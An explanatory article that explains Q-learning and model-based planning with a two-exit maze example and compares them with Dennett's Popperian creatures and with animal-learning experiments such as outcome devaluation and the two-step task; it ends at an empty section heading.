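# Model-based reinforcement learning and tree search as simulated trial and error

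## Reinforcement learning, models and planning in brief

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns from rewards which actions to take. In its simplest form, the agent learns by trial and error, becoming more likely to repeat actions that turn out well and less likely to repeat those that turn out badly. Model-based reinforcement learning adds a model, which predicts what an action would lead to, so the agent can also test an action without taking it. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the paper that introduced the program MuZero, recounts that programs that look ahead in this way have beaten human world champions at chess and Go. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, following Karl Popper, described a kind of mind that similarly tries out actions in thought, so that a bad idea can fail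 without harming the creature that had it. How well that description fits the programs depends on how they work, which takes a few terms to explain.

### A maze with two exits

Suppose an agent stands at the start of a maze and can go left or right. The agent receives a reward of 4 at the exit of the left corridor or 2 at the exit of the right one. There are no other rewards, and the agent can't turn back.

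A *state* is the situation the agent is in. The three that matter here are the start, the left corridor and the right corridor. A state must include everything about the past that affects what happens next. In the maze the agent's position is enough, but a single frame of a video game often isn't, because a still picture of a ball doesn't show which way it is moving. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. At the start it can turn left or right, and in a corridor it can walk on. The *reward* is the number the agent receives at one step, here 0 for the turn and then 4 or 2 for walking out. The task's designer decides how the reward is determined, and the agent cannot change that. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. "Always go left" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin at the start".

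Agents of this kind aim at reward over the long run, and the usual way to add it up is the *return*, in which later rewards count for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The *discount* γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives one step later counts for nine tenths as much. Going left therefore has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and going right has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

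*Value* is the return an agent can expect starting from a state, or from taking an action in a state. It depends on what the agent will do later. The start is worth 3.6 under "always go left" and 2.7 under the coin-tossing policy, halfway between 3.6 and 1.8. The most important quantity below is Q(s, a), the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible from then on.

The return from any step equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the following step. An agent can therefore correct its estimate for an action using its estimate for what comes next, without waiting for the episode to end.

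### Learning the values by walking

A *model-free* agent learns values or a policy directly from the rewards it experiences, and never predicts the next state. The standard example is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins devised in his doctoral thesis of 1989. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, describe it as a method that keeps improving its evaluations of particular actions in particular states. After every real step the agent makes one small correction:

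$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \bigl( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \bigr)$$

Here *s* is the state the agent was in, *a* the action it took, *r* the reward that followed and *s′* the state it landed in. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the agent's highest current value estimate for any action *a′* available in *s′*. The target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), is the reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation. The large bracket is the gap between the target and the old estimate, Q(s, a), and the step size α (alpha) sets how much of that gap each update closes.

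In the maze, every estimate begins at 0 and α is 0.5. On its first walk to the left, the agent turns into the corridor and receives nothing. The estimate for walking on is still 0, so the estimate for "left" stays at 0. The agent then walks out and receives 4, and the estimate for walking on moves halfway from 0 to 4, reaching 2. On the second walk, the turn at the start leads for the first time to a state with a positive estimate. The target for "left" is now 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the estimate rises to 0.9.

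| Walks to the left so far | Estimate for walking on in the left corridor | Estimate for "left" at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 3.50 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 3.88 | 2.93 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 3.56 |

The estimates for the right side change in the same way but are half as large. After enough walks, the agent estimates a value of 3.6 for "left" and 1.8 for "right".

This assumes that the agent tries both directions. An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would, after two walks to the left, never go right. Here that does no harm, but if the exits were swapped, the agent would keep going left for 2 and never find the 4. Practical agents therefore sometimes pick an action at random. Watkins and Dayan proved that Q-learning's estimates converge to the correct values. Their proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, with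 a step size that shrinks at a suitable rate.

After these walks, the agent has stored only four numbers, two for the start and one for each corridor. It has not stored the fact that going left leads to the left corridor, or that the 3.6 is connected to an exit with a reward of 4. The agent doesn't need this information while the maze stays the same, but it would help if an exit lost its reward.

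### Computing the values from a model

A *model* is whatever an agent uses to predict what follows from an action. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, note that model-based reinforcement learning often defines the term narrowly, as a learned function from a state and an action to the next state, together with a predictor of the reward. Elsewhere in AI research, they add, "world model" has come to cover general-purpose simulators with much wider uses. The narrow sense is enough here. A model of the maze has four entries:

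- start, left: go to the left corridor, reward 0
- start, right: go to the right corridor, reward 0
- left corridor, walk on: leave the maze, reward 4
- right corridor, walk on: leave the maze, reward 2

An agent with these entries can chain them from the start. Going left and then on gives 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and going right and then on gives 1.8. Q-learning needed many walks to approach these values, but the agent can compute them without moving. Each chain of predicted steps is a *rollout*, and each rollout here is a *simulated trial*, in which the model predicts the consequences of the actions without the agent undergoing them. A *real trial* is an action that the agent carries out in the actual environment, where it undergoes the consequences.

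The comparison is a little unfair as it stands, since the four entries had to come from somewhere. If a programmer supplied them, the agent needs no walks. If the agent had to find them out, it needs one walk down each corridor, to note what followed what. That is still fewer than Q-learning takes, even with α set to 1 so that each correction closes the whole gap, because news of the payment travels back only one step per walk. The agent must then go down each corridor twice before the start has its proper values. On a path of twenty steps it would need twenty walks, where an agent that builds a model needs one. (Some model-free methods pass a reward back over several steps at once, which closes part of this difference.)

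In real problems, outcomes may depend on chance. A model can then either list every possible outcome with its probability or produce one outcome at random, as a simulated throw of dice would. The second kind is often far easier to build. The agent may also see only camera images, without a label such as "left corridor". Learned models then commonly work on a *latent state*, an internal vector that the agent computes from its observations so far and that is supposed to contain the information that matters for predicting the future.

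There may also be too many rollouts to run. The maze has two, but twenty forks in a row would give 2²⁰, a little over a million, and chess has far more. Agents therefore run only a sample of the possible rollouts, or stop each one after some steps and use an estimated value in place of the rest. This estimate is often learned, much like the numbers in the table above. So most model-based agents contain a good deal of model-free machinery, and the two labels distinguish methods of calculating a value more clearly than they distinguish whole programs.

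A model can be *given* or *learned*. The rules of chess are an exact given model because they determine which position follows from any legal move. A learned model summarizes the agent's own experience and can be wrong. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define planning as any procedure that takes a model and a policy and returns a policy that is better *according to the model*. The new policy is also better in the environment only if the model and the environment rank the two policies the same way. Alver and Precup call a model "performance-resembling" if, for any two policies under comparison, the one that does at least as well in the model also does at least as well in the environment.

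That is a weaker requirement than accuracy. If a model of the maze valued the left exit at 3 and the right exit at 1, both values would be wrong, but the agent would still correctly go left. If the model had the correct value for the right exit but valued the left exit at 1, the agent would go the wrong way.

### Planning at decision time and in the background

There are two common choices for when an agent uses its model. In *decision-time planning*, the agent runs simulated trials from its current state to choose its next action. The agent in the maze stops at the start, runs its two rollouts, compares 3.6 with 1.8 and goes left. It usually then discards the results and plans again from the next state. In *background planning*, the agent uses simulated trials to improve a policy or a set of values that it will use later. The maze agent might simulate the corridors at any time, wherever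 it is, and store 3.6 and 1.8 in its table. When it reaches the start, it looks up the two values and goes left.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-length overview, notes that decision-time planning is much slower at the moment of action. This matters little in a chess game with minutes on the clock, but a great deal for a robot that is about to fall over. The overview also describes the approach as flexible, because an agent can learn its model from experience that contains no rewards and later use that model to pursue any specified reward. An agent that had explored the maze before anyone put money at the exits would already know the layout and would only need to learn the two amounts.

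It is not fully settled whether background planning or decision-time planning performs better. Alver and Precup compared them in theory and in small illustrative experiments, for tasks that call for fast responses. With the classical algorithms, which keep everything in tables, background planning did better, more because of the amount of planning than its timing. Their classical decision-time planner improved a fixed policy by a single step, running rollouts of that policy and picking the most promising action. The background planner, a simplified form of the Dyna-Q algorithm, kept revising its values until they stopped changing.

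With modern algorithms, decision-time planning instead did as well or better, both when the agent learned its model during the task and when it had to transfer what it had learned to a new task. Alver and Precup attribute this to three things: the planning procedures are better, the agent can improve on its stored policy at test time, and these planners update their stored value estimates only from real experience. The last point matters because a planner that trains its values on simulated experience can build its model's errors into them.

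Whether a model is given or learned is independent of whether planning happens at decision time or in the background, but for a long time the two distinctions went together in practice. Researchers developed decision-time planning mostly for board games, where the exact model is known, and background planning for simple grid mazes and video games, where it is not. Learned models then made decision-time planning possible in those settings too.

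The five agents that matter most for the comparison with Popper and Dennett are spread across these possibilities:

- Dyna, an architecture that Richard Sutton proposed around 1990, learns its model from its real steps and plans in the background.
- PlaNet learns its model and plans at decision time, and *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names it beside MuZero as a notable planner of that kind.
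- Dreamer, a series of agents that also learn their model, uses it in the background, to train a policy on rollouts of latent states, or what Zidan and colleagues call "latent imagination".
- AlphaZero, which plays chess, shogi and Go, has the rules as a given model and searches at decision time, though it also uses the results of its searches to train the network that guides later ones.
- MuZero takes over AlphaZero's decision-time search and, as *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* explains, runs it inside a model that it has learned.

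## The Popperian picture and the conditions it sets

The picture that Dennett took from Popper combines two older ideas. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that a brain contains a working model of the world, and Popper compared the growth of knowledge with natural selection. Both ideas are needed, because a model can predict without choosing anything and selection doesn't require a model.

### Bridges, theories and blind variation

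Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, used bridge design as his example of thinking. The engineer translates the planned bridge into numbers or other symbols, reasons from these to new symbols, and translates the result back into a prediction about the real bridge. The engineer could learn much the same thing by building bridges haphazardly and seeing which ones collapse, but that would cost far more.

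Craik defined a model as a physical system that works the same way as the process it imitates, in the respects that matter at the moment. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it combines oscillations in a way that closely follows the rise and fall of the tide. Craik hypothesized that nervous systems also model processes in this way. An organism with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives, conclude which was best and react to an emergency before it arose. He thought animals had a more limited version, enough to avoid some dangers without repeated injury. He also pointed out that every working model must break down somewhere, because it differs from the thing it imitates.

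Craik said little about where the alternatives come from, which was what interested Popper. *Popper's Darwinian Analogy* (Nanay, 2011) traces Popper's comparison to a 1937 talk, in which he described trial and error as the method of both human thought and biological adaptation. In science, conjectures are the variants, and attempts to refute them do the selecting. Testing a belief before acting on it can let a person discard a false belief that might otherwise have killed them. *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (Godfrey-Smith, 2018) quotes the phrase that our theories can "die in our stead" from Popper's Darwin Lecture, given at Cambridge in November 1977. The phrase seems to be older, since Dennett credited Popper with a version of it in an essay first published a few years before the lecture.

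The psychologist Donald Campbell held a similar view, and in a 1960 paper he called the pattern "blind variation and selective retention". Godfrey-Smith notes that by 1974 Campbell was arguing that variation and selection are present in every adaptive process. *Popper and Darwinism* (2010) records that Popper was nearly seventy when he adopted Campbell's term "evolutionary epistemology" for his own theory of knowledge.

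Mutations are blind, in Popper's sense, because the survival of one does not influence which come next. Popper at first took scientific conjectures to be random too, but Nanay argues that he changed his mind in the 1960s. He was probably influenced by the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that scientists adjust a research programme step by step in response to objections. In a 1965 lecture, Popper wrote that even an organism's trials are not completely random, because the organism learns from its mistakes and sets up controls that suppress certain possible trials. Such controls perform part of the function of an inner test by ruling out some trials before the organism makes them.

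### An environment inside the organism

*Why the Law of Effect will not Go Away* (Dennett, 1974) opens with the poet Paul Valéry's remark that it takes two to invent anything. Valéry meant two parts of one person, one that makes up combinations and one that recognizes which are worth having.

The *law of effect* is the psychologist Edward Thorndike's principle that animals repeat actions that had good results and abandon those that didn't. Some behaviourists hoped to explain all intelligent behaviour with it. In an essay collected in *Brainstorms*, Dennett (1981) agrees with them that an explanation of intelligence must not assume that something intelligent is already at work, and that selection by results meets this requirement. But people, and even monkeys, often think out a good course of action that has never brought them a reward, and the law of effect in its usual form can't explain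 how.

Dennett answers with a speculative history. It begins with creatures whose behaviour natural selection has fixed, such as spiders that build webs by instinct. Some of their descendants can change their behaviour through experience and have built-in *reinforcers*, internal events that make the behaviour that led to them more likely to recur. Mutation produces some harmful reinforcers and some useless ones, but a few creatures happen to have reinforcers that respond suitably to things like food and injury, and these creatures survive. Dennett calls them Skinnerian creatures, after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner. They can learn only from real trials, because a behaviour they have never carried out has had no effects that could reinforce it.

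Dennett then supposes that some mutants have an *inner environment*, a region that takes in a potential behaviour and returns feedback on it, so reinforcement can happen before the creature moves. By chance, some inner environments favour behaviour that would be harmful outside, others make no difference, and a few mostly favour behaviour that would succeed. Creatures with the last kind learn faster than Skinnerian creatures and take fewer risks, an advantage Dennett describes using Popper's phrase. Experience can also reshape the inner environment that the genes built, so that the creature gets better at learning.

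A mechanical selector can respond only to a candidate's physical features, such as its pattern of wiring. It will therefore select no better than chance unless those features reliably correlate with what the candidate would do in practice.

Dennett found the same arrangement in the artificial intelligence programs of the time. In a method called *generate-and-test*, a generator proposes candidate solutions, and a tester accepts or rejects them by stored criteria. Dennett identified the tester with part of the inner environment and concluded that selection by an inner environment can work as well as generate-and-test does in programs. Richard Sutton later cited Dennett when he presented Dyna.

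### The tower of creatures

Dennett later turned this history into the Tower of Generate-and-Test, first in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and then, with revisions, in a shorter book. There Dennett (1996), in *Kinds of Minds*, admits that the scheme is grossly simplified and that evolution almost certainly did not pass through it in clear stages. The tower has four floors:

- *Darwinian creatures* can't adapt as individuals. Mutation and recombination produce organisms that differ, and only the best designs survive.
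- *Skinnerian creatures* try out actions in the world and repeat the ones that bring reinforcement. This works as long as none of their early mistakes kills them.
- *Popperian creatures* sort their options first, so that the worst ones never reach the world. Their first moves are therefore better than chance.
- *Gregorian creatures*, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, use social tools for thinking, above all language. As Godfrey-Smith explains, they draw on what many others have found out and don't have to test every option themselves, even internally.

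On the Popperian floor, a filter that accepted or rejected actions at random would be no better than blind trial and error. The filter is useful only if it usually favours actions that would also succeed in the world, and Dennett sees no way for it to do so without a lot of information about that world. Alver and Precup's requirement that a model rank policies as the environment does is a stricter version of this condition.

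However, the filter doesn't need to be a replica of the world. A flight simulator lets pilots safely make mistakes that would be fatal in the air, but Dennett says it would be equally Popperian to train them with a book describing possible emergencies. The book might teach them less, but it would still be far better than trial and error in real flight. Similarly, a creature can have information about what a hot stove does to a finger without having a replica of the stove in its head.

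Dennett also accepts much cruder filters. One is a creature's bodily reaction, such as nausea or fear, to an act it is contemplating. A crawling infant will not venture onto a pane of glass above a visible drop, even if it has never fallen, because the aversion is a product of evolution. A rat can also learn an aversion. If it eats a new food and an experimenter then injects it with a drug that causes nausea, it will later avoid food that looks and smells similar.

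If filters like these are enough to make a creature Popperian, Popperian creatures are very common. Dennett includes mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians, fish and many invertebrates, because they use general information from their surroundings to sort their options before acting. If there are any purely Skinnerian creatures, he expects to find them among the simple invertebrates.

### Godfrey-Smith's objection

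Godfrey-Smith thinks Dennett mishandles his own hierarchy here. If a creature is Popperian whenever experience affects which new behaviours it tries, then classical conditioning is enough to make it Popperian. In *classical conditioning*, an animal learns that one event predicts another and then responds to the first as it already responded to the second. Pavlov's dogs, for example, learned that a bell came before food and began to salivate at the bell. Their behaviour was new and shaped by experience, but they had not compared any options.

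This kind of learning doesn't even need sensitivity to reward. Godfrey-Smith describes an imaginary animal that can't tell good outcomes from bad ones but could still learn which events go together and usefully change the timing of its behaviour. Classical conditioning is also extremely widespread. Even the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, can do it, so with the bar this low, the worm would count as a Popperian creature.

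The deeper problem is that such a filter breaks the pattern the tower is supposed to repeat. In natural selection and in trial-and-error learning, variants appear and their consequences determine which ones last. Moving that process inside the creature means moving the test as well as the variants, so a Popperian creature needs an internal assessor of consequences. A mechanism that merely shapes behaviour by some route other than reward does not qualify. Godfrey-Smith considers this a demanding standard. People meet it, but he thinks it isn't clear that any other animal does, and he mentions some mammals and birds as possibilities.

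Dennett could reply that the original essay describes the inner environment as "just an inner something that selects" and does not require it to select by predicting consequences. But Popper's phrase is about hypotheses, which can turn out to be wrong, and a feeling of disgust at a smell is not obviously a hypothesis. The lenient standard also makes it hard to say what a Popperian creature can do that a conditioned one can't, a difference that Godfrey-Smith's version preserves.

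He also separates Popperian testing from three other abilities that might look like it:

- Abstraction is the ability to apply a general rule to new cases. Bees trained to choose the larger of two objects can pick the larger of a new pair, even when the smaller one is more like the object they chose in training. A bee could do this without trying out either choice internally.
- Causal reasoning goes beyond noticing what follows what. Suppose that wind shakes a branch and fruit falls. An animal that learns associations will expect fruit the next time the wind blows, but one that understands the cause can shake the branch itself. Alex Taylor and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows a puzzle box with a similar structure. The crows did not discover the new action that would have got them the food, but two-year-old children did.
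- Map-making is the ability to build an internal representation of a place. Honeybees can find their way home after disruptions that would defeat simpler methods of navigation. Such a map could support an imagined journey, but an animal might use it only to read off the direction home.

How these abilities fit together isn't settled. Godfrey-Smith suggests that a full inner test may require causal reasoning, because the animal must work out what would happen if it did something. But he allows that an animal might reason about causes without testing options internally, or might reach internal testing through abstraction alone. He therefore replaces the tower above the Skinnerian floor with a network of paths that branch and rejoin. Similarly, an artificial agent may have an excellent model of a building and never use it to compare two routes.

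### Five conditions

The five conditions for Popperian creatures below are assembled from these authors' writings, but none of the authors states them in this form.

1. *Candidates*: the agent considers several actions, or sequences of actions, for the same situation. Craik's organism tries out alternatives, and in Dennett's programs a generator supplies them.
2. *Assessor*: each candidate gets a score that depends on its predicted consequences. This is Godfrey-Smith's requirement, and Craik's engineer satisfies it.
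3. *Selection*: the score decides what the agent does, or what it keeps for later use. Dennett's inner environment works in this way when it makes a behaviour more likely in future.
4. *Sparing*: the agent doesn't carry out the losing candidates. This is the benefit that Popper's phrase describes.
5. *Origin*: earlier selection or learning shaped the inner test itself. Dennett says that the information in the test can come by inheritance or by acquisition.

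A stored rating of an action does not count as a predicted consequence under condition 2. The Q-learning agent in the maze also takes the turn with the higher rating, but it doesn't predict where either turn leads. If a rating were enough, ordinary trial-and-error learners would count as Popperian, and the second and third floors of the tower would no longer be distinct.

Condition 3 includes what the agent keeps because some agents don't act on their simulated trials immediately. A background planner may not reach the relevant situation until much later, but the inner test still counts if its result affects what the agent does there.

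Condition 4 guarantees less than it may seem to, because an agent that learns its model has to collect experience through real actions, and some of them will be bad, like the maze agent's one walk down the poorer corridor. The model only keeps the agent from repeating these mistakes, and perhaps from making similar ones.

Condition 5 differs from the first four, which describe how an agent chooses. An agent could meet those four, and might choose very well, using a test that a programmer wrote. But Dennett wanted to explain intelligence without assuming it, and a programmer who installs a good test brings in intelligence from outside.

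The list does not require candidates to be blind in Campbell's sense, and it leaves open who sets the standard of success.

### Two hard cases and an early robot

The rat that avoids the smell of a food it once ate before vomiting is a hard case because its behaviour looks so sensible. It learned the aversion (condition 5), and the aversion stops it from eating the food (condition 4). If the strength of the aversion counts as a score, then the score also decides what the rat does (condition 3). But the rat may not be predicting anything, because the smell could trigger the aversion directly, as the bell triggers salivation. In that case condition 2 fails. Godfrey-Smith suggests a similar explanation for nematodes, which learn to avoid the taste of bacteria that made them ill. Condition 1 is also doubtful, since the rat may not be comparing eating the food with any alternative.

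A rat with foresight could behave in the same way. It would smell the food, anticipate being sick and leave the food alone. An observer who sees only that the rat turns away can't tell whether it used foresight.

A robot can fail in the opposite way. Suppose it has an accurate simulator but simulates only one action and then always performs it. At the edge of a table, the robot correctly predicts that it will fall, and drives on anyway. It has the predictions that the rat may lack, but it fails conditions 1, 3 and 4 because it considers no second candidate, the score doesn't affect what it does, and it never holds an action back.

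If this robot were changed to stop whenever it predicted a fall, it would stay on the table, and its prediction would decide between continuing and stopping. This would be a very limited inner test, because the robot would never simulate what happens if it stops.

Alan Winfield's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (Robohub, 2014) describes a more capable machine of this sort, an e-puck robot with a *consequence engine* that Christian Blum built with support from Wenguo Liu. Every half second, the engine simulates about 30 possible next actions, each over roughly 70 centimetres of movement. It evaluates the consequences for the robot and for others around it, then blocks the actions that turn out badly. Depending on the robot's purpose, a bad outcome could be one that is unsafe or one that an industrial standard forbids. The robot's ordinary controller chooses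 among the remaining actions.

Winfield called the robot an artificial Popperian creature, referring to Dennett's tower. The name fits the first four conditions well, since the robot has many candidate actions, scores them by their simulated consequences, and doesn't carry out the ones that fail. Vetoing actions is weaker than choosing the best one, but it still affects what the robot does. The simulator, an open-source program called Stage, ran on a laptop connected to the robot by Wi-Fi. Winfield regarded it as logically inside the robot, and none of the conditions depends on where the simulator runs.

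Condition 5 is the difficult one. It is more useful if it requires that learning or selection shaped the test in the agent itself or in its predecessors. Winfield's robot then fails, because people wrote its simulator and decided what would count as bad, and the robot learned neither. An agent that learned its simulator from its own real trials would pass, at least as far as the simulator goes. Since Dennett accepts inherited information, one might say that Winfield's robot inherited its simulator and its standard of what is bad from its makers. But the accuracy of every working simulator comes from somebody's learning, so on that reading condition 5 would exclude almost nothing.

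## Conditioning and foresight compared with model-free and model-based learning

Experimenters can test whether an animal uses foresight by changing what an action leads to, without letting the animal repeat the action, and then seeing what it chooses. This is a better test than watching a rat avoid a food that once made it sick, which doesn't reveal whether the rat used foresight.

Neuroscientists have used experiments of this sort to link animal learning with two families of machine learning methods. They match model-free learning with conditioning, in which past reward makes an action more likely, and model-based learning with foresight, in which the animal works out what an action will bring. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) uses psychologists' terms for this match and proposes that goal-directed actions are model-based and habits are model-free. An action is *goal-directed*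 if it depends on knowing what the action leads to and wanting that outcome at the moment of choice. A *habit* is an action that past reward has stamped in, so the animal performs it whatever the outcome is worth now. If the match were exact, an experiment that separated goal-directed action from habit would also help to identify Popperian creatures.

### The maze after one exit loses its reward

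Suppose two agents know the two-exit maze well. The Q-learning agent has stored values of 3.6 for going left from the starting position and 1.8 for going right, while the other agent has the model with four entries. The reward at the left exit now drops from 4 to 1. The experimenter places both agents in the left corridor several times and lets them walk out, so they discover the change at the exit.

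The Q-learning agent's estimate for walking on in the left corridor falls to about 1. Its estimate for "left" at the start stays at 3.6, because Q-learning corrects an estimate only when the agent takes that action in that state. Back at the start, the agent compares 3.6 with 1.8 and turns left. With α = 0.5, this walk lowers the estimate for "left" to 2.25, which is still above 1.8, so the agent turns left again. The second walk lowers the estimate to about 1.58, and the agent turns right on its third visit.

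The agent with the model changes one entry, the reward for walking out of the left corridor. At the start it computes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for "left" and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for "right", and it turns right on its first visit.

Both agents eventually make the better choice, so their first choice after the change is the best way to tell them apart. If an animal receives outcomes during the test, ordinary trial and error soon hides the difference. Experimenters therefore often test animals *in extinction*, meaning that the action no longer produces any outcome. The same kind of test works on artificial agents.

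### Latent learning

In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published a famous experiment similar to the example above, except that they introduced a reward rather than reducing one. Each rat ran through a maze once a day. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure based on their data, one group found food in the goal box every day and another found none until day 11. On day 12, after a single rewarded run, the second group did as well as the first, and it continued to do so. Tolman and Honzik concluded that these rats had learned the layout without a reward and used it once they had a reason to, which is called *latent learning*.

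A Q-learning agent that starts with every estimate at 0 would learn nothing from ten days without food. After the first reward, the updates would spread back one step per day, far too slowly to reach the start of a long maze by day 12. A model-free method that credited a whole path at once would learn faster, but it would also credit any wrong turns the rat made on day 11.

Tolman explained such results with a *cognitive map*, an internal representation of the maze that an animal can use to find its way. The experiment doesn't prove that the rats had one. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Jensen (2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and objected to the claims, made in many of them, that latent learning proves reinforcement is unnecessary and that a cognitive map is the only explanation. For instance, leaving the maze at the goal box might be mildly rewarding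 to a rat.

Rats' behavior during exploration also affects how well they learn later. In *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026) describe an experiment in which Karn and Munn let rats explore a maze on five consecutive days. One group always finished at the place where food would later appear. A second group explored for the same amount of time, but the experimenters removed them from wherever they happened to be. The first group later learned fastest, and the second still learned better than rats that had not explored. It is not obvious why the end point should matter so much if exploration gave the rats only a neutral map of the layout.

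Tolman's other evidence for maps has held up less well. In his sunburst maze, rats that had learned a roundabout route seemed to pick a direct path to the food when the old route was closed. Duvelle and Grieves, in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, combined the results of experiments with this maze and found poor replicability and little evidence for shortcuts. That weakens the case for a map with directions and distances, but a rat without such a map could still know which corridor leads to which. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that reading Tolman's article on cognitive maps in light of later psychology badly distorts its meaning.

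### Outcome devaluation

*Outcome devaluation* is closer to the changed maze. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson established the method with rats in the early 1980s. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unpalatable, for example by pairing it with illness, while the rat has no access to the lever. Finally, the experimenter returns the lever, but pressing it no longer produces food. The rat therefore can't learn during the test that pressing leads to food it now dislikes. If it still presses less than a rat whose food is still good, it must be using some knowledge of what the lever used to deliver.

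Rats pass this test only some of the time, and an overtrained rat keeps pressing for food it no longer wants. Dolan and Dayan explain that behaviour usually starts out goal-directed and can become habitual with long training, especially when there is only one action and one outcome.

Raising the value of an outcome also changes behavior. In one experiment that Dolan and Dayan describe, some thirsty rats learned to press a lever for water and others for a salty solution. When the experimenters later deprived both groups of salt, the rats that had worked for the salty solution pressed more, even though the lever now delivered nothing. They had learned that the solution was salty before they needed salt.

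People behave similarly. Valentin and colleagues taught volunteers two actions that led to two different foods, then fed them one of the foods until they would eat no more. In a test that was again done in extinction, the volunteers took the action for that food less often. Tricomi and colleagues compared people with little and with extensive training, and found that only those with little training adjusted their behaviour after devaluation.

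Damage to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions, can disrupt either habitual or goal-directed control in rats, depending on where the damage is. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral part remain goal-directed even after long training, while rats with damage to the dorsomedial part become habitual early. These opposite effects would be hard to explain if habits were just a weaker form of goal-directed action.

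### The two-step task

Devaluation is informative only briefly, just after the outcome's value changes. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task in which outcomes keep changing in value. Seventeen adults each played 201 trials in a brain scanner. On every trial, a player first chose between two options, A and B, which led to either a pink or a blue screen. Option A led to pink 70% of the time and blue 30%, and B had the opposite odds. Each screen then offered two more options, each with its own chance of paying money.

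The 70/30 odds stayed fixed, while the chances of payment drifted between 25% and 75%, so the players had to keep learning. They knew in advance that each first option led mainly to one screen, but had to discover which screen.

The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose a player chooses A, lands unexpectedly on blue and wins. A learner that repeats whatever paid will choose A again. A learner that takes the odds into account will raise its estimate for blue and choose B, which is the more reliable way to get there. For example, suppose the player estimates that the best pink option pays 60% of the time, and the win raises the estimate for the best blue option from 40% to 70%. The model-based values of A and B are then:

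$$\begin{aligned} A &: \; 0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.63 \\ B &: \; 0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.67 \end{aligned}$$

Before the win, A was ahead 0.54 to 0.46. Because the player chose A and won, B is now the better choice.

| Previous trial | Model-free learner's next first choice | Model-based learner's next first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | More likely to repeat | More likely to repeat |
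| Rare transition, win | More likely to repeat | Less likely to repeat |
| Common transition, no win | Less likely to repeat | Less likely to repeat |
| Rare transition, no win | Less likely to repeat | More likely to repeat |

The model-free predictions assume that a payment at the end directly changes the value of the first choice. Researchers often fit a model-free learner to this task that, unlike the Q-learning agent, keeps a temporary record of recent choices, so a single payment can change the values of both choices. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* gives the equations for this learner.

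The players' choices mixed the two patterns. A win made them more likely overall to repeat their first choice, as a model-free learner would. But the effect of a win also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, which a pure model-free learner of this kind would ignore. The effect of reward was clear in 14 of the 17 players, the dependence on the transition was clear in 10, and 7 showed both. Daw and colleagues then fitted a learner that takes a weighted average of model-free and model-based values. The median weight on the model-based values was 39%.

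The brain scans also cast doubt on a clean division between model-free and model-based learning. Researchers had most closely associated the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, with model-free *prediction errors*, the gaps between target and old estimate in the Q-learning formula. But its activity also reflected model-based values, more strongly in players whose choices were more model-based. Daw and colleagues suggest that model-based predictions may help train a model-free learner, and they mention Dyna as a related idea in computing.

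### What the two-step task measures

The 39% figure does not directly measure how much foresight people have. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original task gave players no real incentive to be model-based, and it includes data from a newer version in which planning earns more reward. Someone who could plan might reasonably not bother. Dolan and Dayan report that people rely much more on model-free control while doing a second demanding task, which also suggests that the balance depends on effort as well as ability.

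Thomas Akam and colleagues raised a deeper problem in 2015. A model-free learner can produce the model-based pattern if it remembers a little more about the previous trial. Suppose it treats "I just won on blue" as a separate state. Choosing B in that state is rewarded more often than choosing A, so it can learn to choose B there by trial and error. It will then switch to B after a rare transition and a win, without predicting where B leads.

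The task may overestimate foresight in a learner with a clever memory, but it may also underestimate foresight in a person who has misunderstood the instructions. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare argued in 2020 that people who plan with a mistaken idea of the task can appear partly model-free. When the researchers explained the task more clearly, their players' choices became almost entirely model-based. *Accounting for multiscale processing in adaptive real-world decision-making via the hippocampus* also criticizes current experiments for sometimes failing to assess how far an agent uses each strategy.

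It is also unclear whether habits are model-free values. Players in Daw and colleagues' experiment had a strong tendency to repeat their first choice from the previous trial, whether or not it had been rewarded. Such repetition looks like a habit but requires no value estimate. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* raises another possibility in its title. A player who wins after "A, then the upper option" might store the two choices as one sequence and repeat it, which would also make a return to A more likely after a rare transition. An overtrained rat that presses a lever for unwanted food could be relying on a stored value, a tendency to repeat itself or a fixed sequence of movements, because none of the three depends on the food's current value.

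### Classical and instrumental conditioning

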